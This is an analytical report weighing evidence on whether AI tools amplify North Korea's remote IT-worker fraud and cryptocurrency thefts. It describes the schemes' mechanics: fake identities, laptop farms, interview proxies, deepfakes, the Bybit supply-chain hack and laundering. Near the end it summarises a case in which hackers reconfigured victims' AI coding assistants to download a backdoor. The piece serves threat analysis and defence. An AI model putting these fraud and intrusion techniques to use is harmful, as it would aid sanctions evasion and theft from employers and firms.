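# Does AI substantially amplify North Korea's cyber theft and IT-worker infiltration?

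## How North Korea earns money from remote jobs and stolen cryptocurrency

North Korea (the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) uses programmers and hackers to earn foreign currency. The programmers take remote jobs under false or stolen identities and send most of their pay to the state, which is usually called the IT-worker scheme. The hackers steal cryptocurrency, digital money that owners hold in electronic "wallets", from exchanges and other firms. Both activities evade the sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed over the country's nuclear and missile programmes, and help pay for those programmes.

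AI companies, security firms and governments report that North Korean operatives now use AI for both remote IT work and cryptocurrency theft, chiefly large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They disagree about how much this increases the threat, partly because "North Korea uses AI" can mean several things. A worker may use a chatbot without benefiting, or may get a better cover letter from it without increasing the state's income that year. Judging whether AI has raised that income requires knowing how North Korea gets the money and how much it got before capable chatbots existed.

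### From false identity to salary

The fullest public account of the scheme is *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven states that includes the United States, South Korea and Japan. The MSMT reports that several state bodies, including the Ministry of National Defense and the Munitions Industry Department, run teams of IT workers. Each team has a manager who finds its members identity documents and payment accounts and is responsible for meeting a quota of at least $10,000 a month per worker. The MSMT estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 workers lived abroad in early 2025, most of them in China, and that another 450 to 1,200 worked from inside North Korea.

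Workers apply for jobs under invented, stolen or rented identities. An invented identity combines a made-up name with a computer-generated face, a forged licence and a temporary phone number. For about $120 to $160, brokers in Ukraine sell packages that include verified accounts on freelance platforms, LinkedIn and PayPal. Workers apply directly to companies or through platforms such as Upwork and Freelancer, and may pose as referees for their own applications. Mandiant, Google's security firm, found one worker running at least 12 personas in late 2024.

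To pass interviews and background checks under borrowed names, the workers rely on facilitators, people outside North Korea who provide an identity, an address or a bank account, some of them unwittingly. According to the FBI, facilitators in the United States have attended virtual interviews in workers' place and helped workers buy AI services. The U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions to Combat Illicit North Korean Government Revenue* describes a case in which two American men took drug tests on workers' behalf.

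Once hired, the worker needs an address where the employer can send a laptop. The facilitator receives it, connects it to a home internet line, and installs remote-desktop software or attaches a keyboard-video-mouse switch, a device that lets a distant person operate the machine. A home or office full of such computers is called a laptop farm. Workers depend heavily on these farms. In 2024 Polish authorities arrested Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian broker who had supported at least 300 workers, according to the MSMT. Soon afterwards, workers lost jobs with at least two US companies because they could no longer reach his laptop farms.

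The workers often do genuine work, such as building websites, mobile apps and blockchain software. Some hold several jobs at once under different names. The workers' pay goes to accounts that facilitators control, to payment services such as Payoneer and Wise, or to cryptocurrency wallets, and much of it then moves through China. The MSMT reports that workers generally owe half their income to the organisation that sent them, and after further deductions may keep as little as 5 to 10 percent.

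Some remote workers also steal data or extort their employers. Mandiant saw extortion attempts increase from late October 2024, as recently fired workers threatened to publish an employer's data or give it to a competitor. Others copy files while still employed. According to an indictment summarised in *Justice Department Announces Coordinated, Nationwide Actions*, a conspirator overseas used a company laptop in early 2024 to take export-controlled technical data from a Californian defence contractor.

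### How the hackers steal and launder cryptocurrency

The large thefts also begin with a false identity, but the hackers need it only until someone opens a file. The February 2025 theft from the Dubai-based exchange Bybit followed this pattern. It was the largest cryptocurrency heist on record when the MSMT published its findings that October, and US authorities attribute it to a group they call TraderTraitor.

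Bybit kept much of its money in a cold wallet, one that stays offline except during transfers, and several authorised people had to sign each transfer. The hackers targeted Safe{Wallet}, the outside supplier of the signing software. According to the MSMT, they probably posed as recruiters and sent a Safe{Wallet} developer malicious code disguised as a pre-employment test. Running the code probably compromised the developer's computer, which the hackers then used to get into the supplier's cloud account. They altered the web page on which Bybit's staff approved transfers. On 21 February the signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer. By approving it, they gave the hackers control of the wallet, and the hackers took about $1.46 billion.

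TraderTraitor had stolen $308 million from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin in 2024 in much the same way, using a fake recruiter on LinkedIn to deceive an employee of DMM's wallet supplier. The method begins with social engineering, which means deceiving a person to gain access or money, and continues with technical work that few of the people deceived would have recognised.

To turn stolen coins into spendable money, the hackers swap them for major cryptocurrencies such as ether and bitcoin, pass them through mixers, which pool many users' coins to hide the trail, and move them between blockchains through services called bridges. They usually end up with Tether, a coin pegged to the dollar, and give it to brokers, mostly in China, who pay out ordinary currency. The MSMT judges that the hackers had probably cashed out all the Bybit money by September 2025. Less practised thieves can fail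 at this stage. In March 2024, probable IT workers took $62.5 million from a blockchain game called Munchables, could not move it off the game's network quickly enough, and gave it back.

### What the official totals count

Until 2024, the main public estimates came from a UN Panel of Experts. In its last report, published in March 2024, the Panel was investigating 58 suspected attacks between 2017 and 2023 worth about $3 billion, according to The Record's *UN probing 58 alleged crypto heists by North Korea worth $3 billion*. The Panel used information from UN member states and other sources, according to SecurityWeek. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate, according to the United Nations, and the eleven states set up the MSMT to replace it.

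The MSMT's figures are not directly comparable with the Panel's because it uses a stricter count. It includes only thefts that its members, working with Mandiant and the blockchain-tracing company Chainalysis, could attribute to North Korea with a high degree of certainty. By that count, North Korea stole at least $1.19 billion in 2024, about 50% more than in 2023, and at least $1.65 billion from January to September 2025, nearly 90% of it from Bybit. In January 2026, the US State Department added $400 million for the three months after the MSMT's report, bringing the 2025 total to more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

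There is much less evidence for the figures on IT workers' earnings. The MSMT estimates that these workers earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024, "a modest decrease from the prior year", and cites only information from a participating state. In March 2026 the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* put the 2024 sum at "nearly $800 million", the top of the MSMT's range, again without giving a method.

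The MSMT's section on AI is one paragraph long and says that chatbots help North Korean hackers write more convincing phishing messages and develop malware. TraderTraitor and a related group, CryptoCore, have obtained ChatGPT accounts, and in 2025 TraderTraitor also acquired accounts for the Chinese model DeepSeek. Elsewhere the MSMT mentions AI-generated profile faces, the use of ChatGPT to build false identities, and two suspected workers who used AI writing tools while job-hunting in 2024. It claims that AI helped with phishing and malware, but in the other cases only that operatives used it. None of these claims is about money. The MSMT's tables list 40 thefts by date, victim, group and amount but attribute no sum to AI, and its IT-worker estimate has no AI component either, so they don't show how large AI's effect was or that it had none. Most of the period covered by the Panel's $3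 billion figure had passed before ChatGPT existed.

In a joint alert in July 2026, the same eleven governments went a little further, warning that IT workers increasingly use AI to obscure their identities, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. This warning, too, is about the use of AI rather than its effect.

North Korea rejects the whole account. Its UN mission, speaking through the state news agency KCNA, called the MSMT an illegal body with no link to the UN and its cyber findings a fabrication, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Briefs U.N. on DPRK Sanctions Evasion*. The MSMT's members are North Korea's adversaries, and much of their evidence is intelligence that outsiders cannot inspect. But they also used private-sector and open-source material, and 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) rates their report among the most comprehensive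 overviews available. Guilty pleas by several facilitators in American prosecutions further support the account.

### The schemes before capable chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which makes a convenient dividing line. Court cases show the IT-worker scheme in operation well before it.

| Facilitators | Period | US companies | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phagnasay, Salazar and Travis | Sept 2019 – Nov 2022 | no separate figure | about $1.28 million |
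| Prince and others | June 2020 – Aug 2024 | more than 64 | more than $943,000 |
| Christina Chapman | Oct 2020 – Oct 2023 | 309 | about $17.1 million |
| Wang and others | 2021 – Oct 2024 | more than 100 | more than $5 million |

Chapman's case is the best known. At her home in Arizona, she received and labelled employers' laptops, installed remote-access software and filled in identity forms (Fortune, 2025). A judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). About two of the scheme's three years came before ChatGPT's release, but the published totals do not break down revenue by year, so we do not know how much of the $17.1 million was earned before then.

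The first case in the table is smaller, and it shows more clearly how such schemes worked without ChatGPT, because it ended in the month that ChatGPT appeared. The workers needed Phagnasay, Salazar and Travis only to lend their identities, host the laptops at home and help with vetting, which included taking the drug test in a worker's place.

According to the U.S. Justice Department, the FBI and the State and Treasury Departments warned in May 2022 that individual North Korean IT workers could earn up to $300,000 a year and that together they brought in hundreds of millions of dollars annually. That combined total is a baseline for the scheme as a whole, and the estimates for 2024 are of the same order of magnitude.

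North Korea's thefts go back even further. Its hackers took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, turned to cryptocurrency around 2017, and stole more than $600 million from the company behind the online game Axie Infinity in March 2022. They could already use English to deceive specialists. In a 2022 attack that Microsoft documented and the MSMT retells, hackers set up a Telegram group with one real target and two fake members modelled on employees of the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. They discussed trading fees in detail to win the target's trust before sending an infected spreadsheet.

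The two schemes had also already overlapped. Two North Koreans hired as blockchain developers in December 2020 and May 2021 allegedly stole about $915,000 in cryptocurrency from their employers in early 2022, one of them by rewriting the code of his employer's smart contracts, according to *Four North Koreans Charged in Nearly $1 Million Cryptocurrency Theft Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Georgia.

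### What would count as amplification

Amplification here means the jobs, thefts or takings that would not have occurred without AI. For the IT-worker scheme a simple account shows where such an increase could arise:

income = workers × jobs held by each × monthly pay per job × months each job lasts

In a purely illustrative example, a thousand workers who each hold two jobs at $5,000 a month for eight months of the year earn $80 million. If a chatbot writes enough of their code for each to manage a third job, their income rises to $120 million, and the amplification is $40 million. AI could also let weaker programmers or poor English speakers join the workforce, help junior workers pass for senior ones and draw higher pay, or delay the day an employer notices something wrong. It helps less with the laptop for each job, which still has to sit in somebody's house. If hosts are scarce, workers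 can't take a third job, however good the chatbot is.

Now suppose that employers tighten their checks and the average job lasts only five months. With three jobs each, the workers earn $75 million, down from the original $80 million. Whether AI amplified the scheme depends on why employers tightened their checks. If they would have done so anyway, then without AI the workers would have held two jobs each for five months and earned $50 million, so AI added $25 million even though income fell. If employers acted only because AI-made applicants had alarmed them, then without AI the workers would still have earned $80 million, so AI reduced their income by $5 million. Whether income rises or falls therefore doesn't settle whether AI amplified the scheme, and the "modest decrease" of 2024 doesn't rule it out.

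The real inputs are too uncertain for the formula to show AI's effect. The MSMT's headcounts add up to between 1,450 and 3,200 workers, and it gives average earnings of about $10,000 a month for those overseas and perhaps the same for those at home. That makes $174 million to $384 million over twelve months, while the MSMT's own estimate is $350 million to $800 million. Reaching the top of that estimate would take nearly 6,700 workers at the same average earnings. A higher headcount could explain the gap, since the MSMT calls its count conservative and the UN Panel thought in 2023 that there might be 3,000 to 10,000 workers overseas. But an AI effect of 20 or 30 percent would be undetectable in a range that wide, so evidence for it has to come from the separate factors: how many applications succeed, how many jobs a worker holds, and how long the jobs last.

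Revenue from theft is likewise the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average amount stolen. The average means little when one theft accounts for nearly nine tenths of the money stolen over nine months. AI's effect on this revenue therefore depends on whether it made the few enormous thefts possible.

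## What Western and South Korean analysts say AI changes

Analysts who track North Korean operatives mostly agree that the operatives use AI, but disagree about which part of the work it changes. Some think it lets people do jobs they couldn't do before. Others think it makes the same people faster. Still others think neither gain matters much, because the schemes depend on things AI does not supply. Each view concerns a different factor in the state's income, so each implies a different answer to how much AI amplifies the schemes.

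### Skill, speed and human help

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argues that North Korean programmers who lack the coding skill or English for a job can now get and keep one with a chatbot's help, so years of training no longer limit how many workers the state can send. The eleven governments behind the MSMT also think AI helps these workers, but their July 2026 alert made a narrower claim, warning mainly that AI helps them hide who they are.

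Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) stresses speed and describes North Korean IT workers who use AI to maintain false identities for long periods with few resources. Microsoft calls AI a "force multiplier" in such work but says that people still decide on objectives, targets and deployment. On this view, the number of capable operatives stays about the same, but each sends more applications or holds more jobs.

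The more sceptical view is that success still depends on patient deception, human helpers and victims' weak controls. It is based on reconstructions of cases, not records of AI use. For instance, a better chatbot would not have reconnected workers to Oleksandr Didenko's laptop farms after his arrest, and the Bybit theft depended on people who ran a file and approved a false transfer.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because AI can give a person a new capability without giving the state one. A chatbot lets a programmer with poor English write fluently, which is new for him but not for a state that already employs many fluent programmers. *THE OFFLINE TURN*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer cyberwarrior76, argues both that AI has opened North Korean operations to less skilled people and that it has not yet given the country anything it could not have obtained otherwise.

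The three views differ on what North Korea was short of. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that a thousand workers hold two jobs each and that facilitators can host only 2,000 laptops. If AI makes another 500 people employable, income from those jobs does not rise until somebody finds more hosts. If there are spare hosts but too few competent programmers, the same 500 people could raise that income by half. The laptop limit would not apply to freelance work that needs no employer's laptop.

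### How Google's findings changed

The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) has reported repeatedly on attackers' use of AI since January 2025, so its findings can be compared over time. Most of the reports make a general claim about attackers and then describe particular groups. The general claim has changed a good deal, and the findings on North Korea have changed too, but not always in the same way or at the same time.

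Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) is based on Gemini prompts that the company's analysts traced to hacking groups they already tracked. It concludes that AI was "not yet the game-changer" that some people described. The analysts found that attackers were completing ordinary tasks faster, but saw no sign that the attackers were developing novel capabilities.

Nine North Korean groups used Gemini, compared with more than ten Iranian and more than twenty Chinese groups. One of the nine drafted cover letters, looked up average salaries and asked about jobs on LinkedIn. Google linked this to the IT-worker scheme because of who was asking, but acknowledged that many of the questions were normal for any job seeker. Another group repeatedly asked for code to record from a webcam, and Google inferred from the repetition that the group was frustrated with the answers. When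 asked about South Korean nuclear plants, Gemini returned only information that a web search would have found.

Prompts are good evidence that people used AI but poor evidence of its effect, since a request for a cover letter doesn't show whether the letter won an interview. Google was also looking for novel capabilities, but the IT-worker scheme's income depends on volume, so the scheme could grow considerably without them. Google did find that AI let attackers work faster and at higher volume. The January finding is therefore evidence against a technical breakthrough, but not against amplification.

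The general finding shifted in November 2025, when Google reported in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) that attackers had begun to deploy malware that queries a language model while it runs. Joyce, the vice-president in charge of Google's threat intelligence, made a weaker claim, writing that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware. Google listed five malicious programs with novel AI features, not all of which query a model, and had seen three in real operations. One, PROMPTSTEAL, uses a model to write the commands that collect documents from a victim's computer, and the Russian group APT28 used it against Ukraine. Google did not attribute any of the five to North Korea.

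According to the November report, a North Korean group that Google calls UNC1069, which steals cryptocurrency, asked Gemini where wallet applications keep their data. It also had Gemini write excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings, a small but concrete case of AI removing a language barrier. When it tried to obtain code for stealing cryptocurrency, Google disabled the account. Although the report announced a new phase for attackers in general, Google classed UNC1069's use of Gemini with the productivity gains of January. UNC4899, Google's name for activity that overlaps with TraderTraitor, used Gemini to write code and research software flaws, but Google tied none of that work to a particular theft.

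UNC1069 had also begun using deepfake images and videos of people in the cryptocurrency industry to persuade targets to install a supposed Zoom component that contained a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder hidden access. In a later account of an intrusion by the group, Google described this as a move from simple productivity gains to "novel AI-enabled lures". This finding is specific to North Korea, but it concerns the deception at the start of an attack, which the group was already practised at, and it does not show how many targets would have refused an ordinary lure.

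Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) called language models essential tools for government-backed attackers but reported that none had achieved "breakthrough capabilities". Its North Korean example was UNC2970, a group that impersonates corporate recruiters and targets defence firms. The group used Gemini to profile major defence and cybersecurity companies and to map technical job roles and salaries, which would help a false recruiter make a believable offer. Google did connect AI use to an attack by another, unattributed group, which used Gemini to look for particular email accounts and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of them. Google described no such sequence for UNC2970. Because UNC2970's targets were defence firms, the case is better evidence about espionage than about raising money.

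Three months later, Google's May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* used much stronger general language. It described a move towards "industrial-scale" use of AI and the first case in which Google believed that attackers had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Those attackers were criminals whom Google did not link to North Korea. The report also contains Google's strongest claim about a North Korean group. APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether published attack code worked. Google judged that the resulting arsenal "would be impractical to manage without AI assistance".

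Most reports of AI use do not make a claim like this about what would have happened without AI. If Google is right, AI gave APT45 something that extra effort would not easily have provided, and a strict version of the speed view is wrong at least for this kind of work. But the claim is about preparation, and Google did not name a victim APT45 had attacked with the collection or a sum it had stolen.

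By autumn, Google was writing mainly about autonomy. In *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, Townsend (2026) reported Google's September finding that criminals and states increasingly used AI to automate and scale their attacks. In November, Google's latest *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from simple prompts to frameworks in which several AI agents work together with little supervision.

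A North Korean case from the November report is different. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code*, which summarises NK News coverage, reports that UNC1069 broke into several cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. The group got in through AI-enabled social engineering, then changed the settings of the victims' own AI coding assistants so that they downloaded a backdoor. The intruders exploited software that their victims had installed and trusted, much as the Bybit thieves exploited the page on which staff approved transfers. The technique is new and aimed at firms that hold money, but the case does not show North Korean hackers handing an attack over to autonomous agents. The case also supports part of the sceptical view, because the technique worked where victims let a shared file control what the assistant did.

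### What South Korean analysts have observed

Much of the South Korean evidence concerns Kimsuky, a North Korean group that spies mainly on South Korean officials, researchers and others who work on the North. In January 2024, before Google's first report, officials from South Korea's spy agency, the National Intelligence Service (NIS), told reporters that North Korean hackers were using generative AI to look for targets and hacking techniques. They said the agency had not yet seen the hackers use it in an actual attack.

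Genians, a South Korean security company, reported such a use in September 2025. Kimsuky had sent phishing emails in the name of a defence institution, with an image of a South Korean military identity card that Genians judged to be a deepfake. The attached files carried malware. An AI-made image in a real attack is firmer evidence than a prompt. But the image only made the emails more believable, and Kimsuky had been sending convincing emails in other people's names for years.

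In August 2026 Genians went further, reporting signs of generative AI across Kimsuky's whole system of attack, according to 방 (2026) in *"북한, 고도화된 AI로 해킹"...지니언스, 보고서 발간*, a ZDNet Korea news report. *북한 김수키, 자체 AI 환경 구축 정황…해킹 자동화까지 노린다* (서울신문, 2026), published in the daily Seoul Shinmun, reports that Kimsuky appears to run a language model on its own servers, and a retrieval system that finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and passes them to the model. The group uses this to analyse stolen documents. It also seems to have tested ways of automating repetitive extraction and parts of its attacks.

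The evidence for AI analysing documents is stronger than the evidence for AI automating attacks, which the newspaper describes only as apparent testing. Document analysis could matter a great deal to a spy agency that steals more files than its staff can read, but it is less useful to a thief who wants the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet.

A month later, a security company reported traces of OpenCode, an AI coding agent, in malicious files and decoy documents that it attributed to Kimsuky, along with passages of text that nobody had filled in. According to the Seoul Shinmun's *北, AI 에이전트로 ‘자동 해킹 공격’* (2026), the company concluded that AI had begun to automate hacking itself. The traces show that an agent helped make the files, and the unfinished text suggests that no one checked them closely, but this evidence does not show that an agent chose the victims or ran the intrusion.

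The NIS also told lawmakers on 29 October 2026 that North Korea had created a body to direct the development of AI for defence, according to Yoo Young-ha, a lawmaker who spoke to reporters after a parliamentary audit (송, 2026, *국정원 "北, 국방 AI 기술 육성 총괄조직 신설"*). The new body is evidence of military ambition and may eventually give hackers better tools, but it doesn't show that AI has made any thefts or IT jobs possible.

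### Is there a Korean–Western divide?

The date of a report predicts its tone better than the country it comes from. The recent Korean findings sound more alarming than Google's first report, but they are a year and a half newer, and they differ much less from Western findings from about the same time. The NIS in early 2024 and Google in January 2025 both described hackers who used AI largely for research and routine help. In the autumn of 2026, Google's analysts and a company studying Kimsuky both wrote about automation.

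Much of the remaining difference between analysts comes from the evidence each can see. Google reads prompts on its own service, while Genians examines the files and infrastructure behind attacks. Both have studied many of the same operators, since the group Google calls APT43 largely overlaps with Kimsuky. In January 2025 Google reported that APT43 had visited several chatbots and image generators, including tools for making realistic portraits, but could not tell why it had used the chatbots. Eight months later Genians had an AI-made picture from one of Kimsuky's emails, which is consistent with Google's finding.

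TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* reports that Kimsuky used local AI tools partly to evade monitoring. Prompts to a model on the group's own server never reach Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, so if one of these companies sees fewer North Korean prompts in future, a group may have left its service rather than given up AI. cyberwarrior76 makes the same point but considers the move to local tools an adaptation rather than a breakthrough, and counts Genians among the companies whose findings agree on that.

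The victims differ as well. Spying on South Koreans requires Korean, which the hackers speak, although the language has diverged between North and South. Jobs at American companies require English, and UNC1069 wanted Spanish. AI's removal of language barriers, which is central to Anthropic's argument, should therefore matter more abroad than in South Korea. An analyst in Seoul who sees AI mainly as a tool for sorting files and producing documents need not disagree with one in San Francisco who sees it mainly as a way to pass interviews.

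The division of subjects is also incomplete. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of how North Korean groups use AI. The Seoul Shinmun's *北 해킹 조직, AI로 몇 분만에 한국 겨냥 피싱 수십개 제작* (2026) reports that it covered eight groups, many of which used AI for phishing, false identities, malware or intrusion tools. Some produced dozens of tailored PDF files within minutes to target South Koreans. This large time saving supports the speed view in the setting that Korean companies watch. But Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) also stresses that the groups have adopted AI to varying degrees, so a finding about Kimsuky may not hold for TraderTraitor and is even less likely to hold for a programmer looking for work on Upwork.

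The clearest disagreement is among American companies. Anthropic believes that AI brings in people who could not otherwise do the work, while Microsoft's March 2026 account describes human operators doing much the same work with less effort. Google's findings include evidence for both views. It wrote in November 2025 that AI helps less capable attackers regardless of their technical skill or language proficiency, but it classed UNC1069's prompts as productivity gains. In March, Microsoft had seen only early experiments with autonomous agents, limited by unreliability and operational risk. Two months later, Google described far more mature use among attackers in general.

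The South Korean findings on Kimsuky can't settle the disagreement between Anthropic and Microsoft, because evidence that spies sort stolen files faster reveals little about whether an unqualified programmer can hold a job. Answering that question requires evidence of how the IT workers fare when they apply, interview and have to deliver code.

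## Whether AI gets more North Korean workers hired and keeps them employed

North Korean workers use AI at every stage of a remote job, from inventing an applicant to answering a colleague's messages. AI almost certainly lets them send more applications. There is less evidence that it gets them through interviews, and hardly any on whether it keeps them employed longer or raises their pay.

### Identities and applications

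OpenAI described two groups of suspected North Korean IT workers in 2025. The first case study, *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025), describes users who used ChatGPT to write résumés, online profiles and cover letters for invented applicants, often tailored to a particular vacancy. They also created personas to act as the applicants' referees, and wrote social media posts to recruit people who would host laptops or lend their identities.

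OpenAI (June 2025) reported that some users were by then trying to automate this work. Core operators generated résumés in bulk from job descriptions and persona profiles, and drafted advertisements for helpers. Other users, apparently contractors, filled in applications and wrote messages asking the core operators about pay. Some of those posing as applicants seemed to be in Africa.

OpenAI could not determine the location or nationality of the users in either case. It linked them to North Korea because they behaved like known North Korean IT workers, but other fraudsters also use chatbots to tailor résumés. Searching for people to host laptops is a more distinctive sign, but it does not show which country, if any, the users worked for. OpenAI said in February that it saw only a small part of the activity, and in June that it could not assess whether the applications had succeeded.

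Microsoft's March 2026 report describes similar habits among the workers it tracks as Jasper Sleet. They asked chatbots for lists of names that suited a nationality and for the skills a job advertisement required. They used a face-swapping application to put their own faces into stolen identity documents. Sometimes they used slightly altered versions of the same AI-made portrait on résumés under different names, which saved time but left a trail. Microsoft's other example, Coral Sleet, automated more of its work, using AI agents to build fake company websites and test malware. Microsoft presents this group as part of the IT-worker activity too, but most of that work prepares attacks and is not evidence that anyone got a job.

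In February 2026 GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, published an analysis of a North Korean team that had stored its own tools and records on the platform. By September 2024 the team controlled 135 synthetic identities, many of them supposedly Serbian. It used an AI service to blend photographs into new faces, put the faces on forged passports, and ran conventional software to open accounts and contact possible clients. Its database held more than 73,000 leads. Just over 40% of its attempts to pass identity verification succeeded, and it gained access to at least 48 private codebases. Some of the contacts therefore probably led to work, but 48 isn't a count of jobs, because one client can own several codebases.

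Workers were creating many identities before these tools existed. GitLab found another operator, active from May 2021, who ran at least 21 personas and used Photoshop to put their own picture into American documents. Group-IB, a security company, traced a related network of reused personas back to at least 2021. A Reuters investigation published in The Japan Times (2023) described fake LinkedIn profiles and mock interview scripts, and noted that North Korea had been sending workers abroad at a faster rate for four years. Most of that acceleration came before ChatGPT was released.

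The best figures on how often applications lead to job offers come from a single cell. After a suspicious candidate applied to Nisos, an American risk-investigation company, Nisos worked with law enforcement to use the candidate as an unwitting source for several months. Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* reports that the cell's 22 operatives sent at least 166,893 applications in about nine months, from December 2024 to September 2025, and received at least 76 job offers, or about one for every 2,200 applications. On average, each operative sent about 28 applications a day, including weekends, and received three or four offers over the whole period.

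The cell used résumé generators to reach that volume, and few people could tailor 28 applications a day by hand, so AI probably raised the number of applications a good deal. Its effect on offers is harder to judge because Nisos had no cell without AI for comparison. Such a cell might have sent a tenth as many applications, chosen them more carefully and received nearly as many offers. Some offers may also not have led to jobs, since a candidate can still fail a background check.

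### Interviews and hired faces

A chatbot can help a candidate during an interview as well as before it. OpenAI saw personas apparently using ChatGPT to answer technical and behavioural questions in interviews, although they did not use its speech tools. The cell that Nisos tracked used AI coaching and accent training, and colleagues could feed technical answers to whoever was on screen. Microsoft reported that some workers disguised their accents with voice-changing software.

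The evidence for deepfake video is less direct. The security company CrowdStrike (2025), which calls the workers Famous Chollima, judged that they "very likely" use real-time deepfakes in interviews. Its investigators found that workers had searched for face-swapping terms, downloaded a face-swapping application and paid for a subscription. Such a tool could let one strong interviewee interview for the same job several times with different faces. CrowdStrike called this plausible but gave no example, and acknowledged that some technical details "remain speculative".

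The governments that issued the joint alert of 31 July 2026 put more weight on human proxies than on AI. *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), posted by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), lists artificial-looking video as a warning sign. But it also warns that workers are increasingly likely to have proxies open accounts, attend interviews and even meet clients in person.

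Some of these proxies come from third countries. *Code Names, Fake Personas, and Iranian Recruits*, by Flare, a company that sells monitoring for such workers, draws on records from computers that North Koreans are believed to have operated. The records describe recruits from Iran, Syria, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia, and at least two Iranians received offer letters from American employers. Recruiters looked for candidates on LinkedIn and coached them for interviews, according to SC Media's *North Korea recruits Iranian workers for IT job fraud*.

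*北, 서방 IT기업 위장취업 위해 외국인 대리면접까지* (홍, 2026), a Korean summary of an NBC News investigation, reports that at least 14 Iranians have been recruited since 2024 to stand in for North Koreans at job interviews, and that some were offered $500 a month. It links this practice to stricter identity checks. Some interviewers now ask candidates to make movements that would expose an AI filter, or to criticise Kim Jong Un.

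North Korea would have less reason to pay proxies if deepfakes passed every check, so its use of them shows that AI can't handle every interview. A real person can converse without a script, sit a supervised test or meet a manager, and some of the applications that Flare examined got as far as fingerprinting. But the practice doesn't show that deepfakes usually fail, because hiring proxies would make sense even if they usually worked. If a proxy wins one extra job paying, say, $5,000 a month, the first month's salary covers ten months of the $500 fee.

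The use of proxies probably developed alongside deepfakes, rather than replacing them after employers learned to spot them. The recruitment of Iranians goes back to 2024, the year before CrowdStrike published its judgement about deepfakes. Some workers preferred to show their own faces, or an altered version of them. GitLab found a worker in Moscow who made AI portraits of himself in 2025 and looked for helpers in the United States and Britain to keep laptops running, but not to attend meetings. GitLab concluded that checks on a worker's internet location may now be a bigger obstacle than checks on identity.

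AI could also increase the state's income without getting more workers hired. In the cell that Nisos studied, some Americans served as the visible employee while a North Korean did the work, and the Americans probably took half the pay. A worker who can appear on screen with AI's help doesn't need such a partner and could keep up to twice as much of the same salary.

### Doing the work

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, makes the boldest claim about AI, which is that the North Korean workers it describes had a "complete dependency" on AI after they were hired. According to the report, they appeared unable to write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without Claude. Anthropic had found their accounts through public reporting and private exchanges of intelligence.

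Work on the parts of websites and apps that users see made up 61% of the workers' activity on Claude. General programming made up 26%, interview preparation 10% and the server side of software 3%. Anthropic classed about 80% of usage as consistent with active employment. It inferred the workers' dependence on AI mainly from their questions. In examples Anthropic reconstructed from their prompts, they asked how to check whether a programming language was installed, how to use Outlook, and what a colleague meant by a cheerful message about a picnic.

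Such questions suggest that some of these workers lacked knowledge most professional programmers have. But the percentages don't show that the workers depended on Claude, because they leave out work done without it. A programmer who wrote nine tenths of his code unaided and asked Claude for the rest could produce the same breakdown. People also tend to ask a chatbot about what they don't know, so a log of their questions makes them look less capable than they are. The 80% figure is a better guide to where amplification might occur, because it shows that these workers mostly used Claude to do jobs rather than to get them. Claude may therefore have affected how many jobs each worker could hold more than how many offers each received.

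A better test of the workers' dependence on Claude would be whether they kept their jobs after Anthropic banned their accounts. If they could not do their work without Claude, some should have lost their jobs, as others did when Oleksandr Didenko's arrest cut them off from their laptops. Anthropic reported no such losses, but it may have had no way of seeing them, and the workers could have switched to another chatbot. Anthropic relied on public reporting for its statement that the workers held posts at Fortune 500 companies. Its suggestion that each worker can "likely" hold several jobs that would have been impossible without AI is an inference.

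According to IC3's text of the governments' alert, however, the workers "often possess high-level skills" in IT. Both this description and Anthropic's may be accurate, since Anthropic saw only people who had asked Claude for help and the governments gave no figures. But a weak programmer could also keep a job without a chatbot. Some operatives in the cell that Nisos tracked passed their work to a subcontractor, whom they called a "bidder". 홍 reports that North Korea increasingly outsources real work to foreign technicians, apparently because the scheme has outgrown its own workforce. If AI had removed the shortage of capable programmers, as Anthropic argues, North Korea would have less need to pay foreigners to write the code.

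CrowdStrike offers more direct evidence that AI helps workers manage several jobs. In incidents it investigated, workers used chatbots to answer emails and instant messages. CrowdStrike believes these workers are not fluent in English and typically hold three or four jobs at once, but it gave no earlier figure for comparison. In the autumn of 2026, TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* reported findings by the security company Huntress that North Korean applicants had moved into healthcare, sales and marketing. This could be because chatbots let programmers attempt unfamiliar work, or because technology companies had become harder to fool.

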